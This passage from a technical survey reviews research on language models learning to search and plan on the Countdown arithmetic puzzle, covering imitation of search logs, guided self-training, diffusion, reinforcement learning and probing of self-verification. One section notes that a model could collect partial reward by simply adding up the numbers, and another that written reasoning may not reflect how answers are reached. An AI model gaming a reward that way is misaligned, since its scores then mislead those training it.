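1. The model writes a search that fails. From the starting numbers it tries 84 ÷ 14 = 6 and 84 ÷ 2 = 42, and neither leads to 26.
2. The program picks one of these failed first moves at random, say 84 ÷ 2 = 42, and replaces it with the correct first move, 14 + 15 = 29.
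3. It deletes everything after the point where the search arrives at this new state, and the model continues from there with 84, 2 and 29.
4. If the model still fails, the program inserts the next correct step, 2 × 29 = 58, in the same way.

The finished text reads as though the model had explored a wrong branch, turned back and found the right one. Most of it is the model's own writing, so it is much more probable under the model than a search that starts with a hint. The model then trains on these edited searches.

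In the 2024 experiments, this training followed by reinforcement learning raised the score of the 250-million-parameter model to 74.8 percent on familiar targets and 73.3 percent on new ones. Reinforcement learning without the edited searches reached 65.1 and 65.9 percent. Moon and colleagues also tried rewarding the model each time it reached a correct intermediate state. This added less than one point, so the known solutions were much more useful as part of the training text than as a source of reward.

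Moon, Park and Song, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, later applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary self-training, which, like STaR, uses only the model's own successful searches. The table gives the share of puzzles with familiar targets that each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

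| Training | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs' searches only | 55.3% | 63.8% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Plus self-training | 62.3% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| Plus guided self-training | 62.7% | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 96.8% |

Guidance made almost no difference with one attempt and helped only with repeated attempts. Ordinary self-training made the first attempt more reliable but slightly lowered the number of puzzles solved within 32 attempts, which suggests that the model became better at puzzles it could already solve some of the time. Guided self-training gave the model successful searches for puzzles it had been failing, and with repeated attempts it then solved almost all of them.

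A four-number puzzle's search tree has at most 1,465 states. If the Llama model's searches are about as long as those of the earlier models, at 65 states or more, then the 32 attempts that produced the 96.8 percent make over 2,000 visits to states, many of them repeats. An ordinary program could examine the entire tree in fewer steps and solve every puzzle. The 62.7 percent from a single attempt is therefore the better measure of how well the model searches.

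Moon and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the guided model as well, and report that the resulting model needs about half as many tokens as the alternatives. Reinforcement learning after ordinary self-training did not bring this benefit.

### Beyond Countdown

These experiments show that a model can learn to search and backtrack in text, with no program directing it when it solves a puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues tested only Countdown, and they leave open how well the skill would carry over to other problems, especially ones without formal rules. They were optimistic, but expected searches run from outside the model, such as Tree of Thoughts, to be more efficient on realistic tasks in the short term. Their method also starts with examples from programs that can already search the problem. Many real tasks have no such program, although they suggest that Tree of Thoughts could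 supply the first examples.

Later work has applied the idea more widely. *ASTRO* (2025), from Meta, trains general language models to reason like search algorithms, with reflection and backtracking in their reasoning text. Moon and colleagues adapted guided self-training to repairing computer programs, treating each complete attempt at a program as one step of the search. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of competition problems. On CodeContests, the guided model solved 10.5 percent of problems in one attempt and 33.9 percent in 32, compared with 9.4 and 30.4 percent after ordinary self-training. On CodeForces, both models solved 9.7 percent in one attempt, while in 32 attempts the guided model solved 37.6 percent and the other 35.9 percent.

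These gains are much smaller than the gains on Countdown. They also come from training on programming problems, so they show that the training method works on another task. They don't show whether a model that has learned to search on Countdown would search better when it writes code.

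## Countdown with and without written backtracking

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison between written searches and clean solutions with the same computing budget for both kinds of model. On four-number Countdown, the result reversed, and a model trained only on correct solutions and given several attempts beat a model that wrote out its search. On Sudoku, the model that wrote out its search did better.

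The researchers trained two Countdown models from scratch, each with 17 million parameters. The search model learned from the complete logs of a depth-first program on 500,000 puzzles, 57 percent of which the program solved. The direct model learned from the 285,000 successful logs with every wrong turn removed. Both kinds of text have the same layout, so they differ mainly in the backtracking.

### The same computing budget

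At test time, the search model wrote one text of up to 4,096 tokens and got credit if it found a correct solution. The direct model wrote many short answers to the same puzzle, with best-of-*n* scoring. Qin and colleagues measured the cost of each in arithmetic operations. For a text of *T* tokens, the cost is

*L* × (*a* × *T* + *d* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2)

where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *a* is the fixed work per token and layer, and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The second term grows with the square of the length because the model looks back at every earlier token each time it writes a new one.

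For the Countdown models, *L* is 8, *d* is 512 and *a* is about 2.2 million. A 4,096-token search takes about 107 billion operations. An answer of 512 tokens, the longest the direct model could write, takes about 9.7 billion. So the direct model can make at least 11 attempts with the computation used by one full-length search, even though the search has only eight times as many tokens as the longest attempt.

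Each test used 200 new puzzles. On Countdown, the direct model outscored the search model at every budget. Qin and colleagues show most of the scores in graphs, but they report that the search model solved 102 puzzles (51 percent) at full length. Two other models they describe as comparable to the direct model solved 62 percent and almost 70 percent, so the direct model probably scored in that range. The direct model's score rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, while the search model gained less and less from longer texts.

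The Sudoku models had 38 million parameters and worked on hard boards with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. On these boards, the search model was ahead at every budget, but its lead shrank at the largest budgets.

The Countdown result is compatible with the earlier finding by Gandhi and colleagues, who gave each model one attempt and found that the search model solved 51 percent of puzzles and the direct model 26 percent. If a direct model had an independent 25.7 percent chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt, three attempts would solve 59 percent of puzzles (1 − 0.743³). But a model tends to repeat its mistakes and some puzzles are harder than others, so it would need more than three attempts to reach that rate. An equal budget allows at least 11.

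The direct model's lead depends on having a checker. When Qin and colleagues instead scored it on its most common answer, it did about as well as with a single attempt, partly because a puzzle's several correct answers split the vote. The search model depends less on a checker because it compares each final number with the target as it writes. Qin and colleagues leave tasks without an easy way to check answers to future work.

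### Why the written search was inefficient

Part of the problem was that the search model copied a mediocre search program. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong final numbers the program and the search model each reached before finding a solution, and how many failed attempts the direct model made. The search model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, and it was quick on different puzzles from the program. The counts don't show how much computation each model used, because a wrong final number takes up a few lines of a search while a failed attempt is an entire answer.

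A better program to copy would help the search model, but the researchers could not find one. Breadth-first search missed many solutions when it kept few branches, and keeping more branches found more solutions but made the logs longer. Depth-first search sometimes discarded the right branch and stopped early. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies improved the search model almost to the level of the programs, but it still did not outperform the direct model.

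Qin and colleagues also trained both models at sizes from 3 million to 144 million parameters. The direct model improved with size, but the search model did not, and its performance stayed close to the limit set by its training data. On Sudoku, where the program that wrote the logs solved about 97 percent of the boards, both kinds of model improved with size.

The search model also wrote down steps that it could have worked out silently. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained another model on shortened logs that leave out the last step of the search. This model has to judge for itself whether the remaining numbers can make the target, instead of writing out each combination and rejecting it. With two numbers left there are only a few combinations to consider. The model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original search model. It gained 41 puzzles and lost 19, which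 is unlikely to be chance. (The paper describes the solved puzzles as a superset of the original model's, which the 19 losses contradict.)

### When a written search pays off

Four-number Countdown takes three moves, while the hard Sudoku boards leave about 60 cells to fill. Qin and colleagues suspected that this difference in depth explained their results, so they made Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower. In their stacked Countdown, the player gets eight numbers and a target, and must make the fifth number from the first four before making the target from the last four. The direct model's lead became much smaller, and the search model did better at some budgets. When they filled in ten more cells on each Sudoku board, the search model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

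A rough calculation suggests why depth matters. Suppose a model answering directly solves each half of a stacked puzzle 30 percent of the time. It solves both halves 9 percent of the time, so it needs about 11 full attempts on average. A search that can keep the first half once it is solved needs about 3.3 tries at each half, equivalent to 3.3 full attempts. The advantage of search grows as the puzzle gets longer.

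Sudoku and Countdown differ in more than depth, because the Sudoku model also learned from a far more successful program. The stacked puzzles are better evidence that depth matters, since Qin and colleagues produced the training logs for both stacked and ordinary Countdown in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models on the same puzzles, using reinforcement learning. Their method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each puzzle and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

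The search model rose from 51 percent to almost 70 percent at full length, well above the 57 percent of the program it had imitated. Its mistakes were also less similar to the program's. This supports the idea that imitation had been limiting its performance.

After reinforcement learning, the direct model did much better on its first attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles (41 percent, although the paper gives 42.5). But its answers became less varied, so further attempts added little. Before this training, it could already solve all 82 of those puzzles within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning made it reliable on puzzles it used to solve only some of the time, much as ordinary self-training did for the Llama model in the previous section.

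*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to backtrack, using two kinds of examples. Some are complete correct solutions. The others contain the start of a correct solution, one wrong step and a marker that means "go back". The training ignores the wrong step itself, so the models learn to write the marker after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

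At test time, a program outside the model draws several continuations from it. When a continuation contains the marker, the program can remove its last step and have the model try again from there. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. The correct results are then used to train a version that answers directly. Yang and colleagues report a gain of more than 40 percent on Countdown over training on correct solutions alone. The search draws many continuations per puzzle, so part of the gain comes from extra computation unless the baseline gets as many attempts.

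### The false last equation

Without a written search, a left-to-right language model must commit to the first of its three equations before writing the other two. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, trained an 85-million-parameter model of this kind on 500,000 solved puzzles and checked the arithmetic in each equation it wrote. The first equation was false 0.2 percent of the time, the second 7.2 percent and the last 48.9 percent.

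One of their examples has the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87. The model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, and then 11 + 64 = 87, but 11 + 64 is 75. The puzzle could no longer be solved after the second step, because no single operation on 11 and 64 gives 87. A correct solution is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91 and 91 − 4 = 87.

Ye and colleagues call this error "the regretful compromise". In their account, the model detects only at the end that it cannot reach the target, and forces the last equation to fit. A simpler explanation is that every solution in the training data ends with the target, so a model can learn to write the target there without calculating anything. The last equation would then be true only if the earlier steps were right.

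Either way, the error is a sign that the model did not look ahead. The model solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, so false last equations account for about nine in ten of its failures. These false equations are another reason for a checker to test more than the final number.

### Filling in the answer in a different order

Ye and colleagues propose discrete diffusion, in which a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. During training, a program hides random tokens in a correct solution, and the model learns to predict them from the visible ones on either side. An ordinary model always has to predict the first equation from the puzzle alone, whereas a diffusion model sometimes practices predicting it with most of the later equations visible, which is much easier, and sometimes with almost nothing visible. Ye and colleagues argue that the easier versions help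 the model learn the hard one. They also give more weight in training to tokens that the model predicts badly. At test time, the model fills in the tokens it is surest of first.

With 85 million parameters, their diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of four-number puzzles in a single attempt, twice as many as the left-to-right model of the same size. Most of the gain came from diffusion itself, since a version without the extra weighting still scored 87.3 percent. The *Stream of Search* model scored 54.2 percent on new targets after reinforcement learning. With five numbers, the diffusion model solved 46.6 percent and the left-to-right model 5.1 percent. A larger left-to-right model, a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters trained on the same data, did little to close the gap, scoring 51.1 percent with four numbers and 7.4 percent with five.

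The diffusion model also solved 76 percent of the 100 Game of 24 puzzles from the Tree of Thoughts experiments, where GPT-4 with tree search scored 74 percent using 186 times as many tokens. The diffusion model had an advantage because it had trained on half a million similar puzzles, while GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples.

Latent diffusion applies the same idea to a model's internal representation instead of its text. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaDiR*, first train a network to compress each line of reasoning into a small block of numbers, from which an existing language model, left unchanged, can rebuild the text. A language model then learns to produce the blocks by removing noise. If *z*₀ is the correct block and *ε* is random noise, a partly noisy block is

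*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *z*₀ + *t* *ε*

The model learns to predict *ε* − *z*₀, the direction from the correct block to the noise. At test time it starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and moves in small steps toward *t* = 0.

By decoding the blocks partway through, Kang and colleagues could watch a solution form. For the numbers 43, 9, 54 and 25 and a target of 81, the decoded text includes these stages:

- At *t* = 0.8: 43 + 8 = 51, 54 − 24 = 30, 51 + 30 = 81
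- At *t* = 0.6: 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 27 = 27, 52 + 27 = 79
- At *t* = 0.4: 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 30 = 82
- At *t* = 0.25: 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 29 = 81

The first readable version contains the overall plan, which is to add to 43, subtract from 54 and combine the results. Later stages keep this plan and only correct the numbers, including two (8 and 24) that were not in the puzzle. In this example, the model refines one plan rather than trying and rejecting others.

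Kang and colleagues built their system on a general language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The system solved 76.6 percent of four-number puzzles in one attempt, compared with 46.7 percent for the same model with ordinary training. Ye and colleagues' much smaller diffusion model, which can only play Countdown, solved 91.5 percent. With 100 attempts, Kang and colleagues' system was slightly ahead, at 96.4 percent compared with 95.2 percent for Ye and colleagues' model, while the ordinary Llama model reached 65.3 percent.

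The extra attempts helped because Kang and colleagues' method pushes simultaneous attempts apart, so they explore different solutions. It found an average of 7.3 different correct solutions per puzzle, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary model. On puzzles with five numbers, Kang and colleagues report success rates of 38.5 percent in one attempt and 75.2 percent in 100. The 100-attempt scores show how varied the answers are, but they are weaker evidence of planning, since some attempts will succeed by luck.

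### Training a left-to-right model to look further ahead

Two other methods keep the usual order of writing and change only the training. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the next *k* tokens at once instead of only the next one. Its training loss is the average of the *k* prediction errors:

−(1/*k*) × [log *p*₁(next token) + … + log *p*ₖ(*k*th token ahead)]

At test time the model uses only the first prediction and writes one token at a time as usual. The extra predictions matter because the model can make them only if its internal state already contains information about later parts of the solution.

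In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), an 85-million-parameter model scored 60.3 percent on Countdown with ordinary training and 64.9 percent when trained to predict seven tokens at once. Predicting two tokens made almost no difference. On a harder logic task, finding values that make a formula true, multi-token prediction raised the score from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

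The paper examines how the method works on a path-finding puzzle with several routes from a starting point, only one of which reaches the goal. With five routes, a model trained the ordinary way scored 97 percent on its training puzzles but 20 percent on new ones, no better than random guessing. A model that learned to predict three tokens solved every new puzzle. Its internal activity showed that it looked up the goal when choosing the first step, which suggests that it works backward from the goal. This is good evidence of silent lookahead on that puzzle, but the paper doesn't test whether the Countdown model works the same way.

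Next-latent prediction adds a second task to a language model's usual training on text, which is to predict its own next internal state. A small extra network takes the current state and the next token and predicts the state that follows. The training penalizes the difference between the predicted state and the real one. The extra network can also chain its predictions to look several steps ahead. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this forces the model to keep a compact summary of everything relevant to what comes next. The model does not need the extra network after training.

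One Countdown experiment inserts eight blank "pause" tokens between the puzzle and the answer, giving the model room to compute before it commits to a first equation. Ordinary training scored 33.1 percent. Next-latent prediction scored 54.8 percent when predicting one step ahead and 58.7 percent when predicting eight. Multi-token prediction did almost as well with eight steps, at 57.3 percent, but reached only 39.2 percent with one.

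Teoh and colleagues also measured how often the last equation was true. With one step of lookahead, the rate was 54.8 percent for next-latent prediction and 42.3 percent for the next best method, the Belief State Transformer, which trains a second network to read the text backward. They take the higher rate as a sign of better planning, but both rates are identical to the models' overall scores. If all these figures are right, almost every failed puzzle ended in a false equation. The measure therefore shows how the models fail, but it isn't separate evidence that one of them plans better.

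The table compares each method with the ordinary left-to-right model in the same paper, on four-number puzzles with one attempt each.

| Source | Method | Ordinary model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Discrete diffusion | 45.8% | 91.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | Latent diffusion | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Next-latent prediction, eight steps | 33.1% | 58.7% |
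| *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* | Multi-token prediction, seven tokens | 60.3% | 64.9% |

The scores in the last column cannot be compared between rows. The ordinary models alone range from 33 to 60 percent, so differences in the puzzles and the training affect the scores as much as some of the methods do. The multi-token paper, for example, used a million training puzzles instead of 500,000, kept every number and intermediate result below 100, and reported the best score reached at any point in training.

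### Measuring planning without relying on the text

These results make it risky to judge planning by whether a model visibly backtracks. The clearest example is Ye and colleagues' diffusion model when it gets only one round and has to fill in all the blanks at once. It still solved 75 percent of four-number puzzles and ran ten times as fast as the left-to-right model. Its output contains no rejected branches, and it had no earlier draft in which to try any.

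Memorization is an unlikely explanation. If the numbers range from 1 to 99, there are about 4.2 million possible sets of four, each with up to 91 targets, so 500,000 training puzzles cover only a tiny fraction of the possible puzzles. The model must have learned something general about which combinations lead to which targets, although this could be closer to a good heuristic than to an internal search.

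Visible backtracking is an equally unreliable sign of efficient search. Qin and colleagues' search model backtracked all the time, but largely because its training logs were full of backtracking, and it did worse than a model that never backtracked within an answer. The same caution applies to the studies in a later section that count backtracking in reasoning text during reinforcement learning.

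A more direct test is to check whether the target is still reachable after each move. A solver can work this out exactly for four numbers, and the test doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasoning. Ye and colleagues did a version of this by recording which equation first made the target unreachable. The left-to-right model often made this mistake in its first equation, much more often than the diffusion model did, even though the left-to-right model's arithmetic there was almost perfect.

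## Reinforcement learning on Countdown and what the reasoning text shows

Most of the Countdown models described so far first learned by imitating searches or solutions that a program had written. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *TinyZero*, a small, low-cost attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. They started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and rewarded them for solving Countdown or multiplication problems. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations and check them in its reasoning text, for less than $30 of computing. The half-billion-parameter model never learned to reason.

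Countdown suits this kind of training because programs can generate as many puzzles as needed and grade every attempt, and the player needs only basic arithmetic. Schmid (2025) published *Mini-R1*, a tutorial that repeats the recipe, by the end of January 2025. Researchers still train on TinyZero's puzzles, and *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) and *See Every Block Once* (2026) both use them to train diffusion models.

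### How a model earns the reward

The reward usually has a small part for layout and a large part for the answer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) gives this formula:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × answer

The format score depends on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer between the required markers. The answer score is 1 if the expression uses every number exactly once and equals the target, and 0 otherwise. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a correctly formatted (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 scores 1. The expression 25 + 3 + 4 also equals 32 but scores 0.1 because it leaves out the 30.

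The small part of the reward varies between papers. In *Read the Trace, Steer the Path*, a model earns 0.1 for an answer that uses the right numbers but misses the target. It could get this reward on every puzzle by adding up the numbers, so a rising average reward early in training doesn't necessarily mean that the model is solving more puzzles.

In all these versions, the checker does not evaluate the reasoning. A careful search, a lucky guess and a page of false arithmetic all get the same reward if they end in the same correct expression. Guessing also helps training get started. A three-number puzzle has only 48 paths, so random attempts solve it at least about 2 percent of the time, and training can reinforce those few successes.

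### The same training for two models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues used TinyZero's code to train two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained each for 250 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using four attempts per puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30 percent.

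Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. A model that solved every three-number puzzle and no four-number puzzle would score 50 percent, so the overall scores don't show how well either model handles the larger search tree of the four-number puzzles.

To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviors in the reasoning text. The examples here use the 25, 30, 3, 4 puzzle:

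- **Verification** is checking a result against what the puzzle requires, as in "25 + 30 is 55, which is too high".
- **Backtracking** is explicitly dropping an approach, as in "this won't work, so let's try subtracting".
- **Subgoal setting** is naming an intermediate step to aim for, as in "first, let's make an 8".
- **Backward chaining** is reasoning from the target to the given numbers, as in "32 is 8 × 4, so we need an 8".

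Another model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, read each text and counted how many distinct times each of the four behaviors occurred. It answered a separate question for each behavior, and the questions included sample phrases to look for.

Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. Even before training, Qwen used all four behaviors more than Llama did, and more than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this head start matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors that already appear in successful attempts. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, including their pretraining text, so the comparison alone can't show that the behaviors caused the gap.

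### Giving Llama the missing behaviors

Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behavior before reinforcement learning began, a step they call priming. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write attempts at 1,200 Countdown puzzles for each of five sets of examples, and used 1,000 from each set for priming. One set showed only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behavior, and one showed all four behaviors.

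Reinforcement learning then worked much better. Llama matched or exceeded unprimed Qwen when its examples included backtracking. Two control experiments help to explain why:

- **Wrong answers.** Llama trained on examples that showed all four behaviors but never reached a correct answer. It did as well as with correct examples. It evidently didn't need to see solutions, since the reward could teach it which answers were right.
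- **Placeholder text.** Llama trained on examples with either empty reasoning or meaningless filler as long as the real examples. It stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so permission to write more was not enough.

These controls don't show whether the benefit comes from backtracking in particular or from any text that works through several sums and compares the results. All five sets of examples contain backtracking, and the filler contains no arithmetic.

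In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the four behaviors, then rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. The two collections had 8.3 million tokens each. Llama reached about Qwen's level after training on the collection with the behaviors, but improved little after training on the other. Since both collections contained real mathematics, this is better evidence that the behaviors themselves matter. However, the rewriting instructions asked for the behaviors in only one collection, so some of the difference may come from the rewriting rather than the original documents.

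When Llama had learned all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more frequent, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. Backward chaining is the closest of the four to lookahead. It may have declined because, on puzzles this small, trying combinations and checking them earns the reward more easily than working backward from the target.

### What the behavior counts measure

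Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts with remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped these remarks and listed one attempt after another until it found a solution. A count based on such remarks would fall even though the model was still trying alternatives and stopping at the right one. The categories also overlap, so the labeling model could label "32 is 8 × 4, so first make an 8" as subgoal setting, backward chaining or both.

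Qwen's unlabeled list of attempts wasn't an exhaustive search either, because its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for perhaps 20 to 30 written attempts at a four-number puzzle with 1,152 paths. To solve such puzzles regularly, the model has to pick promising combinations early, and it doesn't write down how it picks them.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, provide some evidence on how reliable a labeling model is. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark conversational behaviors in reasoning text, such as posing a question and then answering it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its labels scored 0.76 against a human rater and 0.88 against another model, GPT-5.2. Checking one model's labels with another model can make them look more reliable than they are. Gandhi and colleagues counted different behaviors and used GPT-4o-mini,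 an older and smaller model.

Kim and colleagues also changed how an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama writes. The model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature while the model wrote raised its score on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered the score to 23.8 percent.

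All four of Gandhi and colleagues' behaviors became more frequent when the feature was stronger. Verification rose by about 5.8 instances per text and the others by less than one each. Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came through these behaviors. In their statistical model, the effect through the behaviors was 0.066, with no significant contribution from backtracking, and the direct effect of the feature was 0.228. This suggests that the labeling model's four counts miss more than three quarters of the improvement, though the estimate depends on correlations and on the statistical model's assumptions.

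In *Reinforcement Learning is all you need*, Lian (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown and found that the length of its responses did not reflect the quality of its reasoning. The model also had "aha moments", in which it stopped to reconsider its approach, but these did not always lead to a correct answer.

### When the text doesn't produce the answer

A model can also earn the reward without writing any reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown and found that at some points in training the model wrote only the final equation. This resembles how the diffusion models in the last section search without writing out their reasoning.

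Gai and colleagues asked one of these silent models to write out its thinking. It solved 59 of 100 puzzles, compared with 98 for a model that had kept writing its reasoning during training. Another model, o3-mini, checked both sets of reasoning and found 169 flaws in the silent model's text and 2 in the other's. These results show that reasoning written on request can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answers. The 59 percent is not a fair measure of the silent model's ability, because the request was unlike its training.

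Gai and colleagues also tested whether the text helped the model reach its answer. They cut each text off at 11 evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and made the model answer immediately at each one. If the model gets more accurate as it sees more of its own text, the text is probably helping. Accuracy rose clearly in 76 percent of the texts from the model that normally wrote its reasoning, and in 45 percent of those from the silent model.

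They then built this test into the reward. At six points in each text, they measured the share of immediate answers that were correct, *c*₁ to *c*₆, and subtracted a multiple of this sum from the attempt's score:

0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.1*c*₃ − 0.1*c*₄ − 0.3*c*₅ − 0.5*c*₆

If the model could answer correctly from the start, the sum is 0 and the score doesn't change. If it was wrong at the first three points and right at the last three, the sum is −0.9, and subtracting it raises the score. The model therefore earns more for a solution it reaches through its text than for one it could have given immediately.

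On four-number puzzles with numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100, this raised the single-attempt score from 19.1 to 61.1 percent. Ordinary training reached only 24.0 percent even with 128 attempts per puzzle. On an easier set, with numbers up to 10 and targets up to 50, the score rose only from 79.2 to 81.4 percent.

Some of the gain on the harder puzzles came from partial credit, since the new reward also favors attempts that are right partway through but wrong at the end. When Gai and colleagues applied the reward only to attempts with correct final answers, the gain fell from 42 points to 24. That is still a large gain and good evidence that this small model benefits from working through harder puzzles in writing.

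Gai and colleagues use "premature confidence" for cases where a model settles on an answer early and doesn't change it, and they treat this as a flaw. On Countdown, though, if the early answer is correct, the model can solve the puzzle without writing anything. That makes it harder to learn how the model works from its text, but it isn't a failure to plan.

### How a model recognizes that it has hit the target

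Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, examined the internals of a Countdown model to see whether its written checks reflect a real comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with TinyZero's code until its responses all had the same form. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 with a target of 28, the model tries four combinations and marks each "(not 28)", then writes 40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 and marks it "(this works)". Because the responses all had this form, the researchers could examine the network just before it wrote "this" or "not".

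The researchers first trained probes on the model's internal activity. After the first few layers, the probes usually detected whether the model had found a solution with more than 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers pushed the activity in the "solved" direction on a puzzle with a target of 46, the model wrote 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and said it had the answer.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that make the comparison. The model has 576 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When a correct result had just appeared, 33 of these heads directed at least 10 percent of their attention to the target number in the prompt. The researchers switched off those 33 heads on 300 puzzles that the model had previously solved and confirmed. The model then almost always marked its correct solution wrong and kept trying. Switching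 off just three heads, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect.

So in this model, "(not 28)" does reflect a comparison with the target, but the model compares the number it wrote, which may be wrong. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model wrote 87 − 38 − 3 = 116 − 3 = 113 and rejected it, although the correct value is 46. In another, with 30, 90, 27 and 19 and a target of 74, it tried 90 − 30 − 27 + 19 = 52 four times in a row and missed 30 + 90 − 27 − 19 = 74. Lee and colleagues chose these failures to show the effect of pushing the model toward "solved", so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

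*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trains a Countdown model to send expressions to a calculator while it reasons. A calculator would prevent arithmetic errors but not search errors, so this helps to separate the two.

Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets that also disabled the check, most with 8 to 17 heads. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model could solve these puzzles when given five examples. Switching off the 33 heads disabled its check too, but switching off the three had only a partial effect. The training probably strengthened and concentrated a mechanism the model already had.

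A general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was harder to disrupt. With the corresponding heads turned off, it usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself, so it seems to have additional ways of checking. The experiment also relies on the target appearing in the Countdown prompt. In most problems, a model has no such number to compare its answer with.

### Recognizing a dead end

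Recognizing a solution is easier than recognizing that a partial solution can still succeed. Nwadike and colleagues built ChainSearch, a six-number version of Countdown, to study the harder problem. Every state in a search has a label for whether the target is still reachable from it, the measure suggested in the last section as a replacement for visible backtracking.

The 3-million-parameter model trained first on 6.9 million random searches, to learn how legal moves work, and then on about 808,000 searches by a program that used human players' rules of thumb. The program ranked each state by the number of steps taken plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The model solved 25 percent of its test puzzles after the random searches and 71 percent after the program's searches. The test puzzles' targets never appeared in training. These scores aren't comparable with those on four-number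 puzzles, because ChainSearch lets the player leave numbers out, so many puzzles have short solutions.

The reachability labels may contain errors. The paper gives the state 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 with a target of 425 as an example of a dead end, but the first section showed that this state can still be solved. If a complete search produced the labels, the example is only badly chosen. If not, the probes may have learned from some wrong labels.

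As an earlier section explained, the probes could predict both reachability and the final answer, but pushing the network's activity toward success did not reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the direction:

| How they chose the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between successful and failed searches | 5 | 4 |
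| Direct optimization for correct answers | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, applied to all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 |

Each row is one setting they tested on the same 256 puzzles. Pushing at more points in the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. A test of this size could miss an improvement of a point or two, but not a doubling like the one Kim and colleagues achieved. Kim and colleagues' larger model could still change how it reasoned, whereas the ChainSearch model already searched and backtracked on every puzzle.

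These results fit with those of Lee and colleagues, who could make their model announce a solution even though its result did not match the target (52 versus 46). A signal for whether a branch can still reach the target doesn't specify the next move. Strengthening it may make the network represent its position as more promising without helping it find the right step.

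## How hard a Countdown puzzle is, and how the puzzles are generated

Two Countdown tests that both use four numbers can differ greatly in difficulty, because some targets have many solutions and others only one. Katz and colleagues set out what a planning test should look like, built a generator meant to produce hard Countdown puzzles, and compared how the same models did on its puzzles and on the published Game of 24 puzzles.

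### What a planning test should look like

Katz and colleagues find travel planning too loosely defined to grade. They also object to puzzles from international planning competitions. These are precise, but their designers chose them to expose the weaknesses of existing planning programs, and language models may have different ones.

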